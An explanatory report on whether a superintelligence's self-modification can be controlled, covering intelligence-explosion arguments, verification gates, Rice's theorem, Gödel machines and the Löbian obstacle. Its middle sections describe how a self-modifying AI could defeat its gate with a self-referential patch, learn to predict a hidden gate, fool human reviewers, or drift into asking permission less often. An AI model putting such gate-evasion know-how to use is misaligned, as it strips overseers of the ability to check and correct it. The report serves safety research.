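# Can a superintelligence's self-modification be controlled, and is it rational to bet on it?

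## What would it mean to control a superintelligence's self-modification?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It would be better than people at designing AI systems, and it could use that skill to edit its own code, retrain itself, or build another system to replace it. Controlling its self-modification would mean keeping all or nearly all such changes within limits that people chose. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could do that, partly because they mean different things by these terms.

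### Good's argument

The worry is about as old as the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early arguments, cites a 1951 passage in which Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip people before long and, at some stage, to take control. The classic version came from Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) reproduces its central passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention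 people ever need to make.

Good's sentence ends with the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes this condition, but Yudkowsky's quotation leaves it out. Even so, the abstract of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good also concedes in the abstract that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

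Many writers have since disputed the "unquestionably". The argument assumes that each gain in intelligence provides enough design skill for the next, which may not be true. Yudkowsky illustrates the point with the multiplication factor *k* of a nuclear pile, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron produces. If the equivalent number for intelligence is below one, the gains shrink each round and the process peters out. If it is slightly above one, growth speeds up gradually and people have some chance to react. If it is far above one, the system improves much faster than anyone can follow. So *k* strongly affects how long people would have to inspect each change, but it doesn't affect whether they would know what to look for, and a superintelligence that altered itself only once a year could still alter itself for the worse.

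### Which changes count

Self-modification here means that an AI system changes its own code, goals, learning process or weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training, which determine its behaviour), or builds a new system to replace itself. The successor is the system that results in either case.

The boundary of self-modification is a little fuzzy. When Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff released a draft paper on self-modifying AI in 2013, readers of the announcement argued about whether a system modifies itself whenever it learns a new fact. One of them gave the example of a pocket calculator, which changes its memory whenever someone types a number but never changes its rules. This report draws roughly the same line between memory and rules, though the line blurs if a system's memories steer its behaviour strongly enough.

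Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is repeated self-modification in which each improved version makes the next improvement. The system must also get better at making improvements, so not every program that improves itself qualifies. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of a program that optimises other programs for speed and then processes its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain.

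AI companies use the term less consistently. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) found that some count any use of AI to improve models, while others reserve the term for a fully autonomous process. By the looser definition, recursive self-improvement has been happening for years, since programmers already use one generation of models to write code for the next.

It is also unclear what counts as the "self" in self-modification. Yampolskiy notes that most of the original code may be gone after enough rounds, and suggests reading RSI as "recursive source-code improvement" to avoid the philosophical problem. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks the same question about present-day systems and ties the quality of any self-improvement to the automated signal that replaces human judgment in the loop. That signal is usually a proxy,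 a measurable score used in place of the property people care about. Controlling self-modification mostly doesn't require settling the question of identity, because the limits have to hold for whatever runs next, whether or not it counts as the same system.

Definitions can also decide the conclusion in advance. Yudkowsky mentions a proposal to define self-improvement as an increase in the Kolmogorov complexity of an isolated system (the length of the shortest program that would reproduce it). Under that definition, one can prove that self-improvement grows no faster than the logarithm of time. The proof is valid, but it constrains real machines only if impressive achievements in the world require that kind of growth, and Yudkowsky calls that assumption blatantly false. Proofs about control should also be checked for whether their definitions match what real machines can do.

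### A patch to the planner

Suppose an AI system has a planner, a component that generates possible courses of action, predicts where each one leads and picks the one with the best score. The system notices that its planner wastes time on hopeless options, so it writes a patch to discard them early. The patch doesn't mention goals, but it also tends to discard plans in which the system stops to ask a person for permission, because those plans look slow. As a result, the patched system is faster but asks for permission less often.

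That is a modest change to one piece of code. The same system could also change other parts of itself, and some of those changes would be harder to check than others.

| What changes | In the planner example | Difficulty for people checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and surrounding code | A quicker routine for discarding options | Side effects on behaviour that the code never mentions |
| Weights | Retraining the network that predicts where plans lead | Nobody can read the change line by line |
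| Goals | A new score for ranking plans | Every later choice may shift |
| Learning process | A new way of learning from failed plans | Harm may appear only after further learning |
| Checks on the system | Looser tests for future patches | Every later patch gets easier treatment |
| Whole successor | A new system with no separate planner | There is no old version to compare part by part |

In today's neural networks the rows overlap, because whatever goals a trained model has are somewhere in its weights, not in a separate file. Retraining can therefore change those goals unintentionally.

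The row on checks raises the question of whether some part of the system must stay fixed. Yampolskiy asks whether the encoded goals or the module that verifies changes would have to pass unchanged from one generation to the next, like the stretches of DNA that many related species share. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, observes that in most cases of self-modification one part of a system modifies another while some structure stays fixed, and that theories of superintelligence tend to drop this restriction and let the system rewrite its evaluators, validators and model of itself.

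Freezing one part of an AI while the rest changes is harder than it sounds. In the 2013 discussion, one reader sketched an AI with a fixed thinking algorithm, a fixed decision algorithm that contained the goal, and a database of beliefs that could change. The same reader noted that the goal only makes sense in terms of the beliefs. For example, a planner with a frozen instruction to "ask the responsible person" will behave differently once its beliefs about who is responsible have changed.

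### An outside gate, or a system that keeps its own goals

People might try to control the patch from outside with a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed modification before it takes effect. The engineers write a specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do, such as "the planner never discards a plan because it includes a request for permission". They test the patch against it or look for a formal guarantee, a mathematical proof that the patched system, as modelled, satisfies the specification. A gate is sound if it never accepts a modification that lacks the wanted property, and complete if it never rejects one that has it. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that rejects everything is sound, but such a gate also prevents all improvement.

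The gate that checks each new version has to compare it with the original limits, not only with the previous version. Otherwise, many patches that are each within tolerance can add up to drift, a gradual departure from the intended goals or behaviour. The gate also has to be out of the system's reach, or the system may end up changing the check on its own modifications.

The other route, goal preservation, is to build a system that checks its own changes and accepts only those that leave its goals as they were. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013), the draft mentioned above, models this as an agent that approves the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals, which approve similar agents in turn, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In the planner example, the system would notice that the patched version asks permission less often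 and would reject the patch for that reason, provided that asking permission was already one of its goals. The weak point is that the goals must be right from the start, because the system would preserve a mistaken goal just as reliably.

The two routes correspond loosely to an older division between capability control and motivational control. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) describes capability control as limiting what a system can do, through restricted environments, shut-off mechanisms and tripwires, and motivational control as aiming for a system that does not want to cause harm. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is temporary at best. If so, a gate might hold the early versions in place while people determine whether the goals are right, and builders could use both routes.

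### Three meanings of "in principle"

Yudkowsky has suggested that programmers could, "in principle and in difficult practice", choose an AI's preferences and know that they would stay stable as it improved itself. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable "even in principle". "In principle" can mean at least three things.

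To say that a superintelligence's self-modification can be controlled can mean that at least one possible design makes useful changes to itself and stays within the chosen limits. The changes have to be useful because otherwise a system that never changed its own code would trivially qualify. One example would establish the claim, while denying it means claiming that no possible design meets these conditions. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky on how strong such a denial is: "It only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier."

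Control could mean having a universal judge, a single procedure that correctly determines whether any modification to any system is safe. Such a procedure would be a sound and complete gate, approving every safe modification and no unsafe ones. The planner example requires far less, because people need a verdict on only one patch and can require its author to write it in a form they can check.

Or it can be a claim about builders, that people could find a controllable design, build it, and recognise that they had done so. Recognition is necessary because engineers who install the planner patch without being able to tell whether it is safe have no control over the outcome, even if they are lucky and the patch is safe.

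One of these claims can be true while another is false. Even if there is no universal judge, a controllable system may exist and people may be able to recognise it, much as mathematicians prove particular theorems without a method that settles all of mathematics. A controllable system may also exist without anyone finding it or being able to tell it from a dangerous system that resembles it. In another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky similarly distinguishes what is theoretically impossible from what is only humanly impossible. He thinks it more likely that the problem is solvable but that no one will get around to solving it in time.

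Many disputes come from confusing these claims. A critic of control might show that no universal judge exists and conclude that no system is controllable, while an optimist might argue that safe designs must exist and conclude that a well-funded laboratory will find one. The word "impossible" can also shift in meaning, as Yudkowsky noticed in his own writing. It can mean that something has been mathematically ruled out from stated axioms, or only that "I can't see any way to do that."

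People disagree about how much an existence result would help builders. The announcement of *Tiling Agents* defends idealised models by comparison with chess. Knowing how to play perfectly with infinite computing power is a long way from building a chess computer, but anyone who doesn't know even that is confused about the game. A sceptical reader replied that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, so results about one of them are unlikely to apply to the system somebody eventually builds. Both points seem right, which is why the idealised work is better treated as a test of understanding than as a forecast about real machines.

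### Certainty or a small risk

The answer depends as much on the standard of success as on the phrase "in principle". Yampolskiy's 2022 paper concludes that we can at best get safer AI, never "100% safe AI", and that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where existential impacts are possible. If control means certainty, it can't be achieved, but nobody has that certainty about bridges or pacemakers either. Even a formal guarantee covers the system only as modelled, and the model or the specification may be wrong, or a memory chip may fail.

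The weaker standard allows some risk of failure but requires the total risk to stay small across all the system's changes to itself. There may be very many of these changes, and one bad one could put the system beyond correction. The announcement of *Tiling Agents* asks that no modification bring a significant new risk of catastrophe of its own, and disowns any "chimera of absolute safety-feeling". Testing leaves a new risk with every modification, because a patch may pass all the sample problems and fail on the next one. With a chain of proofs, most of the risk lies in the axioms, which the whole series shares. If the axioms are true of the machine, the hundredth proof is as trustworthy as the first. *Tiling Agents* suggests proof only for certain kinds of change, such as those that affect how the system represents its goals, and only at some stages of development.

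### What a proof of impossibility would have to show

In March 2006, Yudkowsky posted to a mailing list a statement of what anyone would have to prove to show that a stable goal system is impossible. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes it in full. The proof would have to establish at least one of two claims. The first is that an AI cannot copy itself to new hardware, or modify itself in place, with "knowable stability" in the part that determines its goals and a low, bounded cumulative probability of failure over many rounds. The second is that nobody can tie that part, again knowably and with a low cumulative risk, to the consequences the programmers intended, as represented in the AI's own changing model of the world.

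One alternative concerns whether the planner keeps its goal, and the other whether the goal keeps referring to the right thing. The planner may preserve its instruction to ask a person for permission through a thousand patches, while its model of the world becomes so much more detailed that a simulated person satisfies the instruction. Control of this kind requires both kinds of stability, so proving either one impossible would be enough to rule it out. The 2022 journal version omits the "or" between the two alternatives, so a reader could easily take them as a joint requirement.

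To meet this criterion, a pessimist needs more than a proof that certainty is unattainable, because the criterion concerns a low, bounded risk. Showing that no universal judge exists would not be enough either, unless every individual design was also shown to fail. An optimist must show that stability is "knowable", and so cannot just point to a system that happens to stay stable. Yudkowsky does not say who must have this knowledge. An AI might know that its successor shares its goals while its makers cannot check, and optimists could disagree about whether that counts as control. The criterion also covers only goals, so a gate that restricted what a successor could do, whatever it wanted, would need a separate refutation.

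## Can any test tell safe self-modifications from unsafe ones?

No algorithm that always gives an answer can correctly classify every modification to every system as safe or unsafe. The core of the proof dates from the 1930s, and several recent papers apply it to AI safety. It is harder to say what this means for one particular AI system whose builders want to keep it safe.

### The halting problem

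The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. The answer is often obvious, as with a program that prints one word and stops. It is harder to find for a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes, because this program stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses a version of this example. The conjecture was still an open problem at the time, and searches had found no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so running the program had told people very little about whether it would ever stop.

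In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure solves the halting problem for all programs and inputs. Suppose there were such a procedure, called D. A program is text, so it can be the input to another program or to itself. We could then write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses D to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text. G loops forever if D outputs "halts" and stops if D outputs "runs forever".

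G can then be given its own text as input. If D predicts that G halts, G loops forever, and if D predicts that G runs forever, G halts. D is wrong in both cases, so no D can always be right.

The proof doesn't rule out determining whether a particular program halts. G either halts or it doesn't, and some other procedure may well give the right answer about it. If a program halts, running it for long enough will confirm that, but no length of run can show in general that a program will never halt.

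### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can decide such a property for all programs. It does not cover properties of a program's text. As Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a procedure can easily decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states, but safety depends on what a system does.

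The proof shows that a checker for the property could be used to solve the halting problem. For example, suppose a checker could always decide whether a program sorts every list correctly. To find out whether some program T halts on an input I, we could write a new program that runs T on I, ignores the result, and then sorts the list it was given. The new program sorts correctly if T halts, but never reaches the sorting step if T runs forever. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether T halts on I, for any T and I, which Turing showed no procedure can do.

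### A universal harm detector

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the same construction to harm. It starts with a hypothetical function, Harm(R, D), that correctly determines whether running program R on input D would harm people. A second function, Control, blocks harmful runs and allows the rest. A program called HaltHarm then runs any chosen program T on an input I, isolated from the outside world, and calls a routine that harms people if that run ever ends.

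HaltHarm harms people exactly when T halts on I, so a correct answer from Harm about HaltHarm would reveal whether T halts. Since T and I can be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. So Harm can't exist, and neither can Control. Co-author Iyad Rahwan says in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that, in practice, people would not know whether the checker was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain it.

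The proof so far is about programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program, that its input is as complex as the state of the world, and that it can take at least one harmful action. If a single machine will run whatever program its input describes and let that program act on the world, then no procedure can decide for all inputs whether that machine will do harm.

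But a machine that can run any program doesn't have to run every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argues that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and that a system which ran arbitrary programs probably wouldn't count as superintelligent. It also discusses Turing's remark, quoted by Alfonseca and colleagues, that a disciplined person with paper and pencil is in effect a universal machine. People choose what to work out for reasons, and we would hardly call them unpredictable in principle.

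The proof partly supports this objection. It assumes that T, which may be any program, does no harm while it runs in isolation, so universal computing power is not enough to make harm undecidable. Harm becomes undecidable when an arbitrary computation can trigger a harmful action. Designers have some control over that connection, although a useful superintelligence would need some way to affect the world.

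Alfonseca and colleagues also use the busy beaver problem to suggest how hard such checks get in practice. The problem asks which Turing machine (a minimal model of a computer) with a given number of states writes the most symbols before it halts. When they wrote, the five-state case was open, and no one had managed to prove that about 40 remaining machines run forever. An online collaboration settled that case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. There is still no method that works for every number of states, but people were able to settle this case by studying the particular machines that remained.

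In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider draws a much stronger conclusion from undecidability, calling the containment problem fundamentally unsolvable, partly because of this proof. But Haider defines complete control as full prediction and perfect compliance in every possible scenario, and recommends imperfect safeguards to keep the risk manageable. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, likewise conclude that such results rule out 100% guarantees. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves concede that the error rate could be arbitrarily small, as long as it is above zero.

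That concession may leave less room for control than it seems to, because an error rate applies only to a given range of programs, and a superintelligence that modified itself would choose the programs. A test might be right about almost every patch that people write and still be wrong about the ones a superintelligence chooses.

### A patch that defeats its gate

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show what such a patch could look like. They use a score J for how good a program really is. In their simplest version:

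- J(p) = 1 if program p halts on the input 0 and outputs 1
- J(p) = 0 otherwise

The gate is a function V(p, q) that takes the current program p and a proposed successor q, and returns 1 to accept q or 0 to reject it. V must always halt. J(p) is the true quality of p, and it needn't be computable, because it may depend on everything p would ever do. The successor q is a real improvement if J(q) > J(p). A sound gate accepts only real improvements, and a complete gate accepts all of them.

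Suppose V is both. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. Let q be a successor that runs V(p, q), the gate's check of q, and outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if the gate rejects q.

- **If V accepts q**, then q outputs 0, so J(q) = 0 and q is no better than p. The gate has accepted something that is not an improvement, so it is not sound.
- **If V rejects q**, then q outputs 1, so J(q) = 1 and q is better than p. The gate has rejected a real improvement, so it is not complete.

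V always halts, so it has to give one of these answers, and no gate can be both sound and complete.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that self-referential programs like q exist. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, also point out that a program on an ordinary computer can read its own code from memory. Moser and colleagues have formalised their main theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

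Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result, on its own, is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Wiedermann with observing in 2012 that Rice's theorem rules out a general test for whether a modification is an improvement. The newer proof adds an explicit program that is good if the test rejects it and bad if the test accepts it. This program is an extreme case of an AI learning to satisfy its evaluator instead of doing the task.

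The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, not just this odd one, provided that programs don't all get the same score. For example, the score could be 1 for safe programs and 0 for unsafe ones, or it could be a program's average reward in a simulated environment.

### Searching, tossing coins and keeping secrets

Instead of a verdict on every patch, a builder would often need only a procedure that picks one real improvement from a list of proposals and reports failure only if the list contains none. Moser and colleagues prove that no procedure can do this for all lists either, even if it can read the code of the program that generates the list.

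The counterexample is a list whose first entry is a program q that outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 if the searcher doesn't. Every other entry is a copy of p. If the searcher picks q, q is worthless. If it doesn't, q is an improvement, and the searcher has missed the only one on the list. Rice's theorem does not cover this easier task, so the result adds to what was already known.

Letting the gate toss coins doesn't get around the theorem. Suppose such a gate always halts and has at most a one-in-three chance of being wrong about any given patch. Since every run ends, there are only finitely many possible sequences of tosses for each patch. A deterministic machine could simulate them all and return the more probable verdict, which would always be correct. That machine would be a sound and complete gate without randomness, which the theorem rules out.

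Keeping the gate secret limits who can find the bad patch, but the patch still exists. Moser and colleagues call a hidden gate a defence against a specific attacker and warn that it becomes less effective over time, since an AI that sees which of its patches are accepted can learn to predict the gate's decisions. Still, under the theorem, a bad patch counts as a failure even if nobody ever writes it, so secrecy may be more useful to a builder than the theorem suggests.

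Adding memory to the gate fails for a simpler reason. The gate could change its standards according to what it has seen before, but at any given moment its memory has fixed contents, so it is an ordinary gate that some patch defeats. If the memory changes, a different patch defeats it.

### What a time limit buys

All these constructions let q run without a time limit, but real tests have timeouts. Moser and colleagues therefore define a second score, J_T, which is 1 only if the program outputs 1 within T steps. They also limit the number of proposals and the time allowed to generate each one. An exhaustive test can then run p and each proposal for T steps and return the first proposal that scores higher than p. This test always finishes, returns only programs that improve the time-limited score, and finds an improvement if the proposals within its budget include one. The limits can vary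 from case to case, as long as the procedure can compute them in advance.

The self-referential program q no longer causes a contradiction because it runs out of time. To do the opposite of the verdict, q must first run the whole test. But the test takes more than T steps, because it runs each candidate for up to T steps. With a limit of 1,000 steps and 50 proposals, for example, the test could take about 51,000 steps, and q has only 1,000. It therefore scores 0, and the test correctly does not choose it.

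The guarantee applies only to the time-limited score, so relying on it means assuming that whatever matters will show up within T steps. A patch that behaves well for T steps and badly afterwards can pass, and over many updates the time-limited score can keep rising while the true score falls.

Exhaustive testing is also slow, and there is no reliable shortcut. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker which is always right about a program's first T steps must sometimes take about as long as running the program for T steps. Otherwise, a program could run the faster checker on itself and use the remaining time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers, each against programs written to defeat it, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full limit was right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time.

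Real computers have finite memory, so every question about them is decidable, but deciding can take impractically long. A machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, and a checker that is always right may need on the order of 2^m steps. For one megabit, far less than any phone has, that is about 2^1,000,000 steps. Testing an agent that interacts with its surroundings is slow for similar reasons. Moser and colleagues extend the exhaustive test to agents in a finite, computable environment, but with only ten possible observations at each step, a run of 20 steps can unfold in up to 10^20 ways.

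### Cautious gates

A gate that gives up one of the two guarantees is still possible. For example, a gate that rejects everything is trivially sound, and one that accepts everything is trivially complete. For a superintelligence, the gate should keep soundness, because a wrongly accepted change could be impossible to undo, while a wrongly rejected improvement means losing some progress.

A more useful cautious gate accepts a modification only if it comes with a proof that a fixed proof checker can verify. The Gödel machine, a proposed design for a program that rewrites itself, works this way. Such a gate is sound if its proof system is sound, but it rejects infinitely many real improvements.

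A machine can list everything the gate would ever accept by generating all possible proofs and checking each one. No machine can list all the real improvements, because some of them replace a program that scores 0 under J for running forever, and no general method can confirm that a program runs forever. So the gate must miss some improvements. It must in fact miss infinitely many, because if it missed only finitely many, someone could add those by hand and get a complete list.

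With J, the difficulty lies in the old program, because one run is enough to show that a new program outputs 1, but with a prohibition it lies in the new program. Pérez-Acle considers the rule that a program must never perform some forbidden action, and finds that watching a program run catches every violation but can't show that every safe program is safe. For any sound checker of this rule, there is a safe program that it will never certify. That program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound checker can't certify it, so the search never ends and the program never performs the action.

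This program is only slightly longer than the checker it escapes, by about 940 characters in Pérez-Acle's tests. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) uses a different method to reach a related result, that any fixed sound verifier can't certify cases above some level of complexity, even if they comply. Hasan therefore calls for a separate proof with each case.

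The missed programs may not matter much. Pérez-Acle's program does nothing except look for a certificate about itself, so nothing is lost by rejecting it. Self-reference can defeat a gate meant to accept every safe patch and reject every unsafe one, but the most it can do to a sound gate is make it reject a harmless patch. Some of the other missed improvements will be useful, such as a faster planner that is safe only if an unproved conjecture is true. The gate would have to reject that planner until someone proved the conjecture, and we can't tell from the theorems how often such cases would come up.

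Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest that hard cases are rare among programs that nobody designed to be hard. Of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest length tested, but a 128-step test missed none at any length. These programs were tiny and random, and a superintelligence's patches would be neither. The simulations are therefore evidence about ordinary programs, but they provide little evidence about patches that an AI has written to get past the gate.

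### Systems built to be checked

The theorems concern a single procedure for all programs, but a builder has only one system and can choose its design. The CSER reply points out that engineers routinely write programs whose consequences they can work out, and that they can write them in a style that makes this easier.

Melo and colleagues develop this into a proposal, which they later published as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They would start from a finite set of components and operations that provably have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems that are safe by construction, even though no procedure could identify every safe system. They also require the system always to halt, so that a judge function has an output to check for acceptability. If the function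 rejects the output, a filter substitutes a harmless default. A language model that produces a fixed maximum amount of text always halts, but the same model in an open-ended agent loop may not, unless a counter eventually stops the loop.

The filter is only as good as the function it uses to recognise unacceptable outputs. Someone still has to write that function, and Melo and colleagues set that problem aside.

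Gates that accept only what they can check are already in use. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, admits only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones. Pérez-Acle gives the general condition for such a gate, which is that some checkable set must contain everything the gate must admit and nothing it must refuse. The gate may admit or refuse anything in neither group.

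The wording of the specification matters too. Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm a requirement on behaviour only if some finite record can settle it. No finite record can settle "The planner never discards a plan because it includes a request for permission", since the next plan may be the exception. A short record can establish "On this task, the planner asks for permission before its first action", and nothing that happens later can undo it. Builders who adopted the second requirement could be certain it was met, but it covers much less of the planner's behaviour.

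The theorems apply only to automatic procedures, so they don't cover a gate that consults a human being. The self-referential patch works by running the gate as a subroutine, which it can't do if the gate includes a person. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend basing some decisions on human judgment. But human review isn't necessarily reliable. A superintelligence that could predict its reviewer well enough could write patches that look good to that reviewer and behave differently afterwards.

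### Would a superintelligence stay checkable?

A superintelligence may not remain a system that anyone can check. Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss restricted classes of programs for this reason. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change needs a language that can express any computation, and must take in the state of the world. They think the limits formal verification imposes would make such a machine useless for its purpose.

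Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. No algorithm can determine in general whether a system currently certified as safe will still be safe after the next step. The proof again uses Rice's theorem, this time for the property of staying safe under the rule. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can keep its certificate, and that such a system is narrow, not general. A second AI as supervisor would not help, because any supervisor able to audit a general system would also be general and need its own supervisor.

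Gumbau Mezquita also replies to Melo and colleagues, arguing that a finite system that always halts may be checkable at one moment but could modify itself into any of infinitely many other finite systems. A guarantee covering all of them in advance would run into Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no procedure can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure.

These results are about certificates issued in advance for whatever the system may become. A gate has an easier task because it can examine each proposed successor before the change takes effect and require a new proof for that one program. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can certify a single fixed structure, though this may require prohibitive resources. If the gate admits only successors from a checkable class, the system can keep modifying itself and every version will belong to that class, as long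 as the gate stays in force and the system makes only changes that pass.

The objection is more convincing as a claim about lost capability. Gumbau Mezquita describes practical safeguards as sacrifices of some generality, speed or exactness, and restricting a system to a checkable class of changes is one such sacrifice. Some changes that would make a system more capable, probably including retrained weights, will come without a usable proof. A system restricted to changes with proofs would have to do without them, while a competitor's system might not. Computability theory can't be used to estimate how much capability would be lost or to settle who would write the proofs. Perhaps only a superintelligence could write them, and it would then have to justify trusting a successor that reasons better than it does.

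## Can a system prove that its successor is safe?

A system can prove some things about its successor as it would about any other program. If a patch only speeds up a sorting routine, the system can read the new code and prove that it still sorts correctly. This is harder when the successor will make its own decisions by finding proofs, because the older system then has to trust proofs that don't exist yet. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, is an obstacle to that trust if both systems use the same axioms.

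### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, the earlier example of a cautious gate, can rewrite any part of its own software once it has proved that the change is useful. In Schmidhuber's design (*Gödel Machines*, 2003), the machine starts with a proof searcher and an ordinary problem solver, which may be mediocre. It also contains axioms about its hardware, initial state, environment and rewards. Its utility function, u, is typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.

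The searcher generates candidate rewrites and looks for a proof of a statement of this form:

u(switch to the new program at time t) > u(keep running the current program at time t)

When the machine finds such a proof, it hands control to the new program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher. The machine doesn't have to calculate the utility of switching or of not switching, only prove which is higher. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the change.

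The right-hand side of the inequality, the utility of keeping the current program, already includes any better rewrite the searcher might find later, because keeping the program means continuing the search. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting. This is Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, and it holds for any utility function that can be written formally, provided that the axioms are consistent. The left-hand side likewise includes any rewrites the new program would go on to make, so the same proof covers them.

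In practice, the guarantee needs more than consistent axioms. Consistent axioms can still be false of the real machine, and the machine would then prove false things about what a rewrite will do. The guarantee also covers only u. If u gives no weight to asking people for permission, the machine may provably gain by no longer asking.

Like any system that requires proofs before it changes itself, the machine misses some improvements, and Schmidhuber acknowledges that in some specially constructed environments it would never prove a rewrite useful. The search for a proof may also be very slow. Schmidhuber's bound on the search time is the best possible up to a constant factor, but that factor is one divided by the initial probability of the program that writes the proof. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions can have a probability of 10^-20, which makes the factor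 10^20. The machine could replace its slow searcher with a faster one, but the slow searcher would first have to prove that the replacement is useful. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, observe that practical self-improving systems have replaced such proofs with statistical estimates and benchmark scores.

### Löb's theorem

Suppose a Gödel machine evaluates a successor that will also rewrite itself whenever it proves that a rewrite is useful. The machine can establish that the successor will have a proof for each change. To conclude that the changes will in fact be useful, it also needs the principle that whatever its axioms prove is true. Martin Löb showed that the machine can't prove this principle if its axioms are consistent, even though it already relies on those axioms.

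Let T be a system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, and let □φ stand for the sentence "T proves φ". Löb's theorem says that T can prove "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true" only if T can already prove φ. In symbols, where ⊢ means "proves":

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) sets out the proof line by line. The proof uses a sentence ψ that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists.

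1. If T proves ψ, then T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ", because that is what ψ says. T can also verify its own proof of ψ, so it proves □ψ. Putting the two together, T proves φ.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so T ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
3. We assumed that T ⊢ □φ → φ, so T ⊢ □ψ → φ.
4. The sentence □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T has now proved ψ.
5. T can verify that proof, so T ⊢ □ψ, and by step 3, T ⊢ φ.

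Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ for every sentence φ, meaning that if T proves φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, T then proves every sentence, including 0 = 1. Such a system would prove both that a patch is safe and that it is unsafe, so its proofs would be no evidence of either.

### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff turned this into a problem about successors. Their basic agent takes an action only if T proves that the action achieves the goal. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms, so it has to prove that whatever the successor does will achieve the goal. The natural argument has three steps:

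- The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action achieves the goal.
- If T proves that an action achieves the goal, then it does.
- So whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.

The middle step assumes that if T proves an action achieves the goal, then it does. Löb's theorem creates a problem here, known as the Löbian obstacle. A consistent T can prove this step for a particular action only if T can already prove that the action achieves the goal. If the designers add the step as a general axiom, T becomes inconsistent and the agent can prove that any successor is safe, even an unsafe one.

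*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) illustrates the problem with a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it, using the same axioms. When the assistant reports that it has proved a statement, the machine can't act on the report, because it learns only that the statement is provable, not that it is true. It has to check every line of the proof itself, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

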